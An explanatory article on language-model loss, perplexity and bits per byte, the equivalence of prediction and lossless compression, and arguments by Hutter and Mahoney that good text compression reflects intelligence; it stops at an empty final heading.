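# Compression and predictive loss as general measures of machine capability

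## What do loss, perplexity and bits per byte measure?

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their answers by picking one piece after another according to these probabilities. Researchers can also use the probabilities to grade the model. They take a passage it has not seen and record the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. Loss, perplexity and bits per byte are three ways of reporting the result. Some researchers regard this result as a measure of general machine capability, because predicting text well seems to take knowledge and reasoning.

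### Next-token prediction and loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which often has 100,000 or more entries. In English, a token averages four to five characters (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025, *Large language models and the entropy of English*). At each position, the model uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one.

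Suppose a text begins "The capital of France is" and continues with "Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 1/2, the penalty at that position is −log₂(1/2), or 1 bit. The penalty would be 2 bits for a probability of 1/4, about 10 bits for 1/1000, and almost zero for 0.99. The penalty uses a logarithm because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the penalties add up to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the whole passage.

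The loss is the average penalty. For a text of N tokens x₁, x₂, … and a model that gives probabilities q,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where the bar means "given" and the sum runs over all the tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. The body of text on which researchers compute a loss is the corpus, and they normally choose held-out text, meaning text that was not in the model's training data. In *pre-training*, the first and longest stage of building a model, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower this same quantity over an enormous corpus. The total loss in bits is also, almost exactly, the size of the smallest file into which a technique called arithmetic coding can pack the text with the model's help.

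### Perplexity and bits per byte

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, or e^loss when the loss is in nats. A model that spreads its probability evenly over k tokens has a loss of ln k and so a perplexity of k. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as the roll of a fair eight-sided die. Speech recognition researchers used perplexity long before chatbots existed, and *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) described it as the most widely used measure of a language model's quality.

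Both loss per token and perplexity depend on what counts as a token. A tokenizer that cuts text into short pieces gives the model many easy predictions (the end of a word is simple to guess once the beginning is known), and a tokenizer with long pieces gives it fewer and harder ones. Two models can then read the same text and have their penalties divided by different numbers. Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters:

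bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss in nats ÷ ln 2

Take two models with different tokenizers and the same held-out text.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 2.00 nats | 1.70 nats |
| Average token length | 4.5 bytes | 3.6 bytes |
| Perplexity | 7.39 | 5.47 |
| Bits per byte | 0.641 | 0.681 |

Model A gives a text of one million bytes a much higher probability than model B does, even though model B has a clearly lower perplexity. Model A makes about 222,000 predictions on the text, with a total loss of roughly 641,000 bits. Model B makes about 278,000, with a total loss of roughly 681,000 bits. Model B's perplexity is lower because perplexity depends on the average loss per token, and its larger total is spread over more tokens.

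Some papers use measures closely related to bits per byte. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides by characters, which gives bits per character. The two figures are nearly equal for plain English, where most characters take one byte, but they differ in scripts that need two or more bytes per character. *zip2zip* (2025) reports perplexity per byte, which ranks models in the same order as bits per byte. It is 1.56 for model A and 1.60 for model B.

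Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers call it independent. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models. An untrained model gives nearly equal probability to every token, so its loss per token is about the logarithm of its vocabulary size, and the model with the smallest vocabulary scores best. Bits per byte should score these models equally, since none has learned anything, but it doesn't. As the vocabulary grows, each token takes more bits but the text needs fewer tokens, and the two effects do not cancel. The untrained model with the best bits per byte has a vocabulary of about 24,000 on English web text, 504 on Hindi and about 117,000 on Russian.

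Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can have all three desirable properties: only the true probabilities get the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and untrained models all get the same score. Bits per byte has the first two, which seem the right ones to keep when the aim is to find out how well a complete system predicts text. However, it scores the tokenizer and the model together, so a researcher cannot use it to isolate the model's contribution.

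### Matching the context

Comparisons also have to control how much earlier text each model can use. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can use at once, and more context generally means a lower loss. Scheibner and colleagues measured this effect in four models and found that the loss on web text was still falling slowly after 10,000 characters. A model with a long window can therefore achieve a lower loss than a better model with a short one. Huang and colleagues gave all their models the same window of 1,900 tokens, which was long enough for every test question they used. This match is only approximate, because 1,900 tokens cover about 8,600 bytes for model A above and 6,800 for model B.

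A document longer than the model's context window has to be processed in parts. If a researcher simply cuts it into blocks, the model must predict the first tokens of each block with almost no context, and this happens more often for a model with shorter blocks. A sliding window reduces the problem. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the window moves forward by a quarter of its length at a time. With a window of 2,000 tokens, a researcher would score the first 2,000 tokens, move the window ahead by 500, score only the 500 new tokens, and so on. Every token after the first window then has at least 1,500 tokens of context. The drawback is that the model has to process most of the text about four times.

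### Entropy and the avoidable part of the loss

Even a perfect predictor would not reach a loss of zero, since writers have real choices about what to put next. Information theory gives the limit a definition. Let p be the true probabilities with which a source produces each possible outcome x, and q the probabilities that a model gives. Then

- entropy: H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)
- cross-entropy: H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)
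- KL divergence: D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) ÷ q(x)]

Entropy is the average penalty for a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is the average penalty for one that uses q instead. Since −log q(x) equals −log p(x) + log [p(x) ÷ q(x)], averaging both sides over the source gives

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Suppose a source produces the letter A three quarters of the time and B one quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits per letter. A model that assigns the two letters equal probability has a loss of exactly 1 bit per letter. The remaining 0.189 bits are the KL divergence, the extra loss caused by the model's wrong probabilities. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Probabilities that are more confident or less confident than the true ones therefore raise the expected loss above its minimum.

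For text, each probability is conditional on everything before it, and the loss on a large held-out corpus estimates the cross-entropy, which is the entropy of the text plus a KL divergence. A better model could reduce only the KL divergence.

Nobody knows how large each part is. To compute the entropy, one would need the true probability of each continuation after each possible context, and almost every context longer than a few words occurs only once. Counting works only for very short contexts. Cover and Thomas (1991) point out in *Elements of Information Theory* that a table of which letter follows each group of three already has 531,441 entries. Any model's loss gives an upper bound on the entropy but no lower bound, and better models keep lowering the upper bound. In experiments by Scheibner and colleagues, the loss on web text showed no sign of leveling off, so they consider it possible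 that the entropy per character falls towards zero in very long texts. The loss on poems was higher and did seem to flatten out, though they could not tell whether this came from poetry itself or from how much of it the models had seen in training.

When two models predict the same text, the entropy is the same for both and cancels out when we subtract their losses. The difference of 0.040 bits per byte between models A and B is therefore entirely a difference in KL divergence. But the ratio of their avoidable losses depends on the entropy, which we don't know. If it were 0.60 bits per byte, model A's avoidable loss would be about half of model B's. If it were 0.30, A's would be only about 10% smaller. So we can use loss to rank models and measure the gap between them, but not to tell how far either is from perfect prediction.

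### Estimates from human readers

The first serious attempts to find the entropy of English used people as the predictors. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, started from letter statistics. If 26 letters and a space were all equally likely, each symbol would carry just under 4.8 bits. Taking into account how common each letter is lowers this to about 4.0 bits, using the frequencies of pairs lowers it to 3.3, and using those of triples lowers it to 3.1. To go further, Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) relied on any fluent reader's knowledge of the language.

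Shannon showed his subject the beginning of a passage, had the subject guess the next letter until the guess was right, and wrote down the number of guesses for each letter. These numbers contain the same information as the text, because an exact twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could use them to reconstruct it. The entropy of the text therefore equals the entropy of the sequence of numbers, which is far simpler to study because most of them are 1. When the subject knew the previous 100 letters of a biography of Thomas Jefferson, 80 of 100 first guesses were correct.

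Guess counts show the order in which a reader ranks the letters, but not how strongly the reader prefers one to the next, and so they give a range instead of a single figure. If qᵢ is the share of letters found on guess number i, the bounds are

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

A reader could guess right on the first try 80% of the time and on the second try the other 20%. If every letter had an 80% chance of being the first guess and a 20% chance of being the second, the text would carry 0.72 bits per letter. If instead 60% of the letters were certain and the other 40% each had two equally likely candidates, the guess counts would be the same, but the text would carry only 0.4 bits per letter. The two formulas correspond to these extremes. With 100 letters of context, Shannon's data gave bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

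The range is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Shannon warned of considerable sampling error. His proof of the lower bound holds only for an ideal guesser, although he thought the bound was loose enough to more than offset people's imperfect guessing. The experiment also used only one subject, as *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) notes.

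In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced guessing with betting, which makes people reveal how confident they are. Each subject divided their money among the 27 possible next symbols, and the stake on the correct one paid 27 for 1. After n letters, a subject who started with one unit has a fortune of S = 27ⁿ × b, where b is the product of the fractions bet on the letters that came up. Rearranging gives

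log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S = −(1/n) log₂ b

The right-hand side is the loss, in bits per letter, of a model whose probabilities are the subject's bets. Someone who spreads the money evenly never gains or loses and has a loss of just under 4.8 bits per letter. Each doubling of the fortune lowers the total loss over the text by one bit. Cover and Thomas report an estimate of 1.34 bits per letter from 12 subjects betting on 75 letters of the same Jefferson biography. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives a range of 1.29 to 1.90 for individual subjects and 1.25 for a weighted average of their bets.

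Betting, like any method of prediction, yields only an upper bound on entropy, and Mahoney argues that this bound is too high because people overrate unlikely events. Cover and King also doubted that English has a single entropy, since it comes from many sources, each with its own. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites 0.54 bits per byte for Llama 3.1, a model Meta released in 2024, on the Pile, a varied collection of text. That is below Shannon's lower bound, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the text is different, the model had more than 100 letters of context, and the alphabet includes capitals and punctuation.

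### Base models and benchmarks

A base model has only been pre-trained, and few people use one directly. Developers turn it into an assistant or agent through post-training, which is further training on instructions, human preferences or rewards for completing tasks. A base model's probabilities are forecasts of how a text will continue, but after post-training they mostly reflect what the assistant ought to reply. Huang and colleagues limited their main comparison to base models because, they argued, post-trained models no longer predict arbitrary text.

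People usually test what a model can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. HumanEval consists of short programming problems, and the score is the share for which the model's code passes a set of tests. Benchmarks are much closer than loss to the downstream tasks people care about, such as answering questions or writing software. But each benchmark covers only what its makers put into it, and developers can train towards it. Loss requires no questions or answer key, and anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute it on text written last week. But it is always measured on a particular corpus, and it is an open question whether it reflects general capability or only skill at predicting that body of text.

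## Are prediction and compression the same thing?

A lossless compressor shortens a file so that a matching program can restore the original exactly. Zip programs do this without a language model, but any model that assigns probabilities to text can also serve as a compressor. The size of the compressed file is the model's total loss in bits, plus at most 2 bits. Conversely, some compressors can be converted into equally good predictors, but if a widely believed conjecture in cryptography is true, there are also perfect compressors that nobody could convert in any practical amount of time.

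### From predictions to a compressed file

A good compressor gives likely texts short codes and unlikely texts long ones. Arithmetic coding does this by giving every possible text its own stretch of the number line between 0 and 1, with a width equal to the text's probability. The compressed file is a binary number that picks out that stretch.

Suppose a source produces only the symbols a, b and c, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 at every position. To compress the text "ab":

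1. Divide the line from 0 to 1 in proportion to the probabilities. The symbol a gets the interval [0, 0.5), b gets [0.5, 0.75) and c gets [0.75, 1). The round bracket means that the upper end belongs to the next interval.
2. The text starts with a, so keep [0, 0.5) and divide it in the same proportions, into [0, 0.25), [0.25, 0.375) and [0.375, 0.5).
3. The next symbol is b, so keep [0.25, 0.375).
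4. Describe this interval in binary. The first digit chooses the lower half of the line (0) or the upper half (1), the next digit chooses a half of that half, and so on. The digit 0 gives [0, 0.5), 01 gives [0.25, 0.5), and 010 gives [0.25, 0.375), so the code is 010.

The final interval is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 wide, which is the probability of "ab" and corresponds to −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. The decompressor makes the same divisions. The interval for 010 lies inside the one for a, so the first symbol is a. Within that interval, it lies in the part for b, so the second is b. Decoding also requires a way to determine where the text ends, such as a fixed length or a special end symbol.

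The procedure is the same with a language model, except that the proportions change at every step, because the model reads the tokens so far and supplies new probabilities for the next one. The decompressor runs the model on the tokens it has already recovered, so it gets the same probabilities. According to *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026), this works only if the model, the tokenizer and all the settings are identical at both ends. A slight difference in one probability could shift a boundary and make the decompressor pick the wrong token, and the text after it would probably be wrong too. Mahoney argues that people cannot compress text well, although they are good at judging which sentences are likely, because no two people would agree exactly on the probabilities and one person's estimates change over time.

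### Why the overhead is at most 2 bits

The intervals in this example line up exactly with the binary divisions of the line, but usually they don't. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through an example in which invented probabilities give the string "AIXI" the interval from 0.322 to 0.341. The interval is 0.019 wide, which corresponds to 5.7 bits. Six binary digits specify a piece of the line about 0.016 wide, but no such piece fits entirely inside the interval. A seven-digit piece does fit, and its code is 0101010.

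The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let q(x) be the probability that the model gives to a whole text x, which is also the width of its interval. If we cut the line into binary pieces no wider than half of q(x), at least one piece must lie completely inside the interval. This takes −log₂ q(x) digits, rounded up, plus one more. The code cannot be shorter than −log₂ q(x), because a piece cannot be wider than the interval that contains it. So

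−log₂ q(x) ≤ code length < −log₂ q(x) + 2

The left-hand side is the model's total loss on the text. Averaging over texts from a source with true probabilities p gives the expected length, which, as *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) also notes, lies between the cross-entropy and the cross-entropy plus 2 bits. Since cross-entropy is entropy plus KL divergence,

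expected length ≤ H(p) + D(p‖q) + 2

Here the entropy and the KL divergence are totals for a whole text instead of averages per token. Shannon proved in 1948 that a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another cannot have an expected length below the entropy. The last term is the extra length from writing the result in whole bits.

The 2 bits are for the entire text, so they make no practical difference. Model A from the previous section had a total loss of about 641,000 bits on a text of one million bytes. Computers also round their numbers, but Delétang and colleagues note that this adds a negligible number of bits with 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. *Real-Time Text Transmission via LLM-Based Entropy Coding over Fixed-Rate Channels* (2026) reports essentially no overhead from arithmetic coding on five Project Gutenberg texts, whether the predictor was GPT-2 or the newer Llama 3.2.

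A code that handled each token separately would do much worse than arithmetic coding. If a model gives every token in a 1,000-token passage a probability of 0.99, the total loss is 14.5 bits, and arithmetic coding needs at most 16. A code that gave each token its own codeword would need at least 1,000 bits, because a codeword can't be shorter than one bit.

### Compressing pictures and sound with a text model

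Delétang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used this method to test how general the predictions of large language models are. Their main model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained almost entirely on text. They gave it one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches from ImageNet and recorded speech from LibriSpeech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. The image patches were grayscale, with one byte per pixel, and the researchers reduced each sound sample from two bytes to one. So that a text model could read these bytes, they converted each one to a text character and separately stored the one bit that didn't fit.

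Chinchilla compressed the images and the speech better than programs designed for the purpose. According to the paper's abstract, it reduced the image patches to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%, but the paper's table of results gives 48.0% and 21.0%. The image format PNG reduced the patches only to 58.5%, and the audio format FLAC reduced the speech only to 30.3%. These percentages leave out the size of the model, which at two bytes per parameter is about 140 times the size of each dataset.

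The researchers attribute the result to in-context learning, meaning that a large model can pick up the patterns of a passage while reading it. Their small models could not do this. One with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia text to 17.0% of its original size but made the images and the speech more than twice as large. A file that grows to 215.8% of its size corresponds to a loss of about 17 bits per byte. Giving all 256 possible bytes equal probability would have produced a loss of only 8 bits, so the small model was giving high probability to the wrong bytes.

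Later work has weakened the audio result. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, point out that almost nobody distributes sound at one byte per sample, because the quality is too poor. They tested Llama 2, a text model with 7 billion parameters, on LibriSpeech recordings at the usual two bytes per sample. Llama 2 reduced them to 61% of their original size and FLAC to 57%. FLAC compressed better than Llama 2 on every dataset but one, a set of spoken digits at one byte per sample, which FLAC made larger.

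Long and colleagues also trained models directly on sound. These models clearly beat FLAC at one byte per sample and beat it by a smaller margin at two, but did worse than FLAC at three. The researchers suggest this is possibly because the finest detail in a three-byte recording is partly noise, which FLAC may already store about as compactly as possible. Text models seem to transfer some skill to other kinds of data, but the advantage over specialized audio software depended largely on the coarse recordings.

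### From a compressor to predictions

Any compressor implies a set of probabilities. In arithmetic coding, a code of L bits takes up 2⁻ᴸ of the interval between 0 and 1. We can read any other compressor's codes the same way, so a text with a 10-bit code gets a probability of 1/1,024. If no code is the beginning of another, their intervals do not overlap, so the probabilities add up to at most 1.

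This gives probabilities for complete texts, but a language model has to give probabilities for the next token. To find the probability that "Paris" comes next, we would have to add up the probabilities of all the complete texts that start with the given words followed by "Paris", then divide by the total probability of all the texts that start with the given words. There are far too many such texts to list.

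Delétang and colleagues used a shortcut. They compressed the text so far, then compressed it again with each possible next byte added, and compared the lengths. In symbols, if ℓ is the length of the compressed file in bits, the weight of a next byte b after the text x is

2^(ℓ(x) − ℓ(xb))

and dividing each weight by the sum of all of them gives probabilities. If adding "e" lengthens the file by 2 bits and adding "q" lengthens it by 6, then "e" is 16 times as probable as "q".

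"Language Modeling Is Compression" tests gzip, a common compression program, as a text generator. Given the first 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords, gzip produced strings of letters and punctuation with hardly a recognizable word. The language model Chinchilla continued the same passage with grammatical sentences about peers and their titles. The paper acknowledges that looking only one step ahead is not enough to get good samples from gzip.

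*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) identifies a problem with the shortcut that even a much better compressor would not fix. Compressed files have a whole number of bits, so the ratio between any two weights is a power of 2. For example, a source might produce 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, whatever came before. The closest the shortcut can get is 2/3 and 1/3, which adds 0.014 bits per symbol, or about 14,000 bits over a million symbols. Going the other way, from the correct probabilities to a compressed file, adds under 2 bits in total, however long the text is.

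### Compressors that keep texts in order

Mazor and colleagues found a condition under which the conversion works without this loss. They call a compressor *monotone* if it preserves order, meaning that whenever one text comes before another in the dictionary, its code also comes before the other's code. Arithmetic coding has this property because it lays the texts out along the line in dictionary order. These are the codes for all two-symbol texts from the source with symbols a, b and c:

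| Text | Probability | Code |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 1/4 | 00 |
| ab | 1/8 | 010 |
| ac | 1/8 | 011 |
| ba | 1/8 | 100 |
| bb | 1/16 | 1010 |
| bc | 1/16 | 1011 |
| ca | 1/8 | 110 |
| cb | 1/16 | 1110 |
| cc | 1/16 | 1111 |

Their theorem concerns *efficient* programs, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the text. It has two parts:

- If an efficient predictor has an expected total loss within δ bits of the entropy, one can build an efficient order-preserving compressor whose expected code length is within δ + 2 bits of the entropy.
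- If an efficient order-preserving compressor has an expected code length within δ bits of the entropy, one can build an efficient predictor whose expected total loss is within δ bits of the entropy.

Arithmetic coding proves the claim about building a compressor. To build a predictor, Mazor and colleagues feed random coin flips into the decompressor as bits, stop as soon as the bits form a valid code, and take the text that comes out. A text with a code of L bits comes out with a probability of at least 2⁻ᴸ, since this is the chance that the first L flips match its code. Some sequences of flips may match no code, and the procedure assigns these to the text whose code comes just before them. A predictor that uses these probabilities therefore has a total loss of at most L bits on that text, so its expected loss is at most the compressor's expected code length.

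The predictor still needs probabilities for single tokens, which are easier to find if the compressor preserves order. Texts with the same beginning are adjacent in dictionary order, so the random bit strings that decode to them also form one unbroken block. In the table, four random bits can take 16 values. Eight of them, from 0000 to 0111, give texts that begin with "a", and two of those, 0100 and 0101, give "ab". The probability of "b" after "a" is therefore 2/8, or 1/4, as it should be.

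Longer codes have too many strings to count one at a time, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, but finding the two ends of the block is enough. A binary search does this quickly. It decodes the string in the middle of the range, checks whether the text comes too early or too late in the dictionary, and discards half of the range. About 1,000 steps locate each end. If the compressor scrambled the order, the relevant strings could be scattered over the whole range, and there would be no general way to count them quickly.

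Mazor and colleagues think this explains why compressors built from language models are so much better than language models built from compressors. It can only be part of the explanation. In experiments by Delétang and colleagues, gzip reduced the Wikipedia text to 32.3% of its size, or about 2.6 bits per byte, while Llama 2 reduced it to 8.9%, or about 0.7 bits per byte. Even converting gzip's codes perfectly into probabilities would only guarantee a loss of 2.6 bits per byte, and the resulting predictor's samples would still be poor.

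### Texts that are easy to compress and hard to predict

Mazor and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, no conversion works for every good compressor, whether or not it preserves order. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If someone picks a random input and reveals only the output, every efficient program has a negligible chance of finding an input that gives this output. The usual candidate is multiplication of large primes. A computer can multiply two primes with hundreds of digits almost instantly, but nobody knows an efficient method for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem. Most researchers believe that they do exist, and modern cryptography relies on them.

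If one-way functions exist, so do *pseudorandom generators*, programs that stretch a short random string, called the seed, into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from true randomness. Mazor and colleagues use a generator g that doubles the length of its seed. Their source picks a random n-bit seed x and outputs the 2n-bit string g(x), followed by x.

These texts are easy to compress. The compressor keeps only the seed x, and the decompressor runs the generator to recover g(x). The code always has n bits, which is exactly the entropy of the source, because the seed is the only random choice. But the compressor does not preserve dictionary order, because the order of the texts depends on g(x), which comes first in each text, while the order of the codes depends on x.

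A predictor has to predict g(x) before it sees the seed. Suppose an efficient predictor had an expected total loss clearly below 2n bits. Since losses are never negative, its expected loss on g(x) alone would also be clearly below 2n bits. It would then often give g(x) a much higher probability than 2⁻²ⁿ, the chance of getting any particular string from 2n coin flips. It could only rarely do this for truly random strings, because the probabilities of all 2²ⁿ strings add up to 1. Checking the predictor's probabilities would therefore be an efficient test for telling the generator's output from true randomness, and by the definition of a pseudorandom generator no such test exists.

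Every efficient predictor therefore has an expected loss of nearly 2n bits or more, while the compressor needs only n. The theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer, but if it applied exactly to a seed of 1,000 bits, the compressed file would be 1,000 bits and the expected loss would be at least about 2,000 bits. The gap grows in proportion to the length of the text, unlike the fixed 2 bits for order-preserving compressors. It comes entirely from limited computing time, since a predictor with unlimited time could try every possible seed and work out the rest of g(x) from its first part.

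The loss depends on the order of the text. If the source wrote x first, a predictor would incur a loss of n bits on the seed and could then calculate g(x) with no further loss. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same point with a number followed by its prime factors. Multiplying 103 by 149 to get 15,347 is easy, but factoring 15,347 takes more effort, and factoring numbers of several hundred digits is infeasible.

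Texts like these are easy to write, however, because a program can choose the factors first, multiply them, and print the product before the factors. Arnon and colleagues show that a generator which works strictly from left to right needs enough private memory to store the factors while it writes the product. A generator that can insert tokens anywhere in its output doesn't need this memory. A program can therefore produce a kind of text without being able to predict it.

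Mazor and colleagues also consider the case in which one-way functions do not exist, even in a weaker form that is hard to reverse only at infinitely many input lengths. They prove that every efficient compressor with efficient decompression could then be converted into an almost equally good predictor, with a small statistical error, even if the compressor did not preserve order. Whether the equivalence covers all good compressors or only order-preserving ones therefore depends on the unproved conjecture that such functions exist.

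Limited computing time can also keep a compressor far from the shortest description. Mahoney gives the example of a billion zero bytes encrypted with the key "foobar". That description is very short, but without the key the file looks like random data, and a program would have to guess the key or break the encryption to compress it. Zimand (2024), in *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression*, proves more generally that one-way functions exist if and only if there is some source that is easy to sample from but whose texts are hard on average to compress almost optimally.

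Documents sometimes put a result before the calculation behind it, and a left-to-right predictor may need extra bits to encode such passages. But the sources in these proofs are artificial, and the theorems don't show how closely ordinary writing resembles the output of a pseudorandom generator or how large the effect is in English.

### One score under two names

The cryptographic limit does not affect how researchers score language models. They turn a model into a compressor with arithmetic coding, which ranks models in the same order as their loss, so the compressed size always follows from the loss. Long and colleagues point out that this lets researchers calculate how well a model compresses without running the coder. Dividing bits per byte by 8 gives the compressed size as a share of the original, which is about 8.0% for model A and 8.5% for model B from the previous section.

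Showing that a model compresses text well is therefore the same as showing that it has a low loss on that text, and it adds no separate evidence of intelligence. This equivalence holds whatever the text is about. A table of three probabilities, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, predicts and compresses the source of a, b and c as well as possible, and it has no other abilities. If compressing human writing well does require knowledge or reasoning, it must be because of what people write about.

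## Why might compressing text well require intelligence?

People write about facts, calculations and plans, so a predictor that understands these should need fewer bits to encode their text. In the Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who funds a prize for compressing Wikipedia text, removes 12 words from a Wikipedia passage about HTML and XML, two formats for marking up documents. Some gaps can be filled without any understanding. The passage starts with "HTML and XML documents", so a program that only matches patterns could guess the two words missing before "documents" at the end. Another gap calls for a verb form such as "represented", which takes some grammar. The passage also omits the number of types of reference but then lists them, so a reader who can count will fill in "two". Guessing the first missing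 word, "SGML", requires knowledge of markup languages.

Each of these guesses saves bits, but the example doesn't prove that a program needs understanding to make them. "Two" is a common word before "types". A program that cannot count might give it a probability of 1/4, so encoding it would take 2 bits, and learning to count would save only those 2 bits. Hutter offers a more general argument that connects compression to good decisions, and Mahoney offers one that connects it to conversation.

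### From short programs to good decisions

Hutter informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. His argument has three steps:

1. The shortest program that reproduces past observations gives the best predictions of future ones.
2. An agent that can predict its environment well can act well.
3. An agent that acts well in many environments is intelligent, by definition.

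Hutter illustrates the link between compression and prediction with 1,000 digits that begin 14159. Someone who sees no pattern in them can neither compress them nor predict the next one, but someone who recognizes the decimals of π can replace them with a short program that also gives the next digit.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, makes this step precise. It uses every program that assigns probabilities to sequences of observations. A program of k bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so each additional bit halves the weight. The overall prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions, and each program gains or loses weight depending on how well it has predicted so far.

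Suppose some program of k bits computes the true probabilities of the source. The weighted average gives any sequence at least 2⁻ᵏ times the probability that this program gives it, because the other programs can only add to the sum. Loss in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of probability, so the average's total loss is at most k bits more than the program's. For a program of 1,000 bits, the extra loss is at most 1,000 bits, whether there are a million observations or a billion.

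This guarantee assumes that a program can simulate the source. k also depends on the programming language, although Mahoney notes that changing the language adds at most the length of a translator between the two. That extra length hardly matters for a billion observations, but with a few dozen it can determine which explanation counts as the simplest.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter described in 2000, adds decisions to this scheme. The agent and its environment are programs that exchange messages. The environment also sends numerical rewards, and the agent tries to maximize their total. AIXI gives more weight to possible environments with shorter programs, as in Solomonoff induction, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

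Solomonoff induction and AIXI are both uncomputable, so no program can carry them out exactly. Even the length of the shortest program that prints a given text, called its Kolmogorov complexity, is uncomputable. Mahoney gives the standard proof. If a program could compute this length for any text, a slightly longer program could go through all texts in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least 10,000 bits. But this second program would be far shorter than 10,000 bits, so the text it prints could not have that complexity. Hutter defined a restricted version of AIXI, called AIXItl, with limits t on running time and l on program length. Its running time grows in proportion to t × 2ˡ, so raising the length limit by one bit doubles the running time.

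The second step of the argument requires more than prediction. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict exactly what position each move leads to, but finding a good move requires searching through many possible continuations. AIXI has unlimited time for this search, unlike real agents. Hutter names compression and utility maximization (choosing the actions with the best expected results) as two key ingredients of intelligence, but a compression score measures only the first.

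Hutter's contest also replaces the wide range of environments with a single text, one gigabyte of Wikipedia, because it contains about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult. On the Human Knowledge Compression Contest website, he argues that a program that compressed this text better than a human should be smarter, and that most people would agree that exceeding human performance in this way amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is an empirical claim that the theorems about AIXI do not imply. *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (2015) proposes a measure closer to the theory. It would test a compressor on data from simple programs and measure progress by the highest level of complexity up to which it can solve every problem.

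### From the probability of texts to conversation

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mahoney argues that an ideal text compressor could pass:

1. People produce some texts more often than others, so each text s has a probability P(s).
2. A machine that can compute P(s) for every text can also compute the probability of an answer a to a question q. It is P(a | q) = P(qa) ÷ P(q), where qa is the question followed by the answer.
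3. If the machine chooses its answers with these probabilities, they have the same distribution as a person's answers, and the judge cannot tell the two apart.

If 8 in every billion texts begin with a certain question, and 6 in every billion begin with that question followed by "yes", the machine should answer "yes" three quarters of the time.

Mahoney first assumes that the judge and the human contestant assign the same probabilities to possible answers. He argues that dropping this assumption makes the machine's task easier, because people differ and the judge has to expect some variation. A judge who overlooks an odd answer also helps the machine.

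A perfect predictor of human text would, almost by definition, answer questions the way people do, so its answers would sometimes be wrong. If a third of people would repeat a popular myth when asked about it, the predictor would also repeat it a third of the time.

Mahoney also claims, mistakenly, that people must implicitly know P(s) because their own speech and writing follow it. People can write texts they could not predict, such as the previous section's example of a huge number followed by its prime factors. Perfect prediction therefore sometimes takes more ability than the writers have, and a machine could be as intelligent as people without coming close to it.

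Whether a machine can learn these probabilities from text alone is a separate question, which Mahoney considered open in 2006. He thought people could probably learn through words anything that a written test could check, just as a blind person can learn that the sky is blue. Hutter makes a similar point about Helen Keller, the deaf and blind author.

Imperfect language models can also be useful, and Mahoney gives speech recognition as an example. Given a sound x, the program looks for the text s with the highest value of P(x | s) × P(s). The phrases "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound almost the same, so P(x | s) is about equal for both, and the choice depends on P(s), which the language model supplies. The model's probabilities don't have to be exact, as long as it gives "recognize speech" a clearly higher one.

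### How much can a small prediction error cost?

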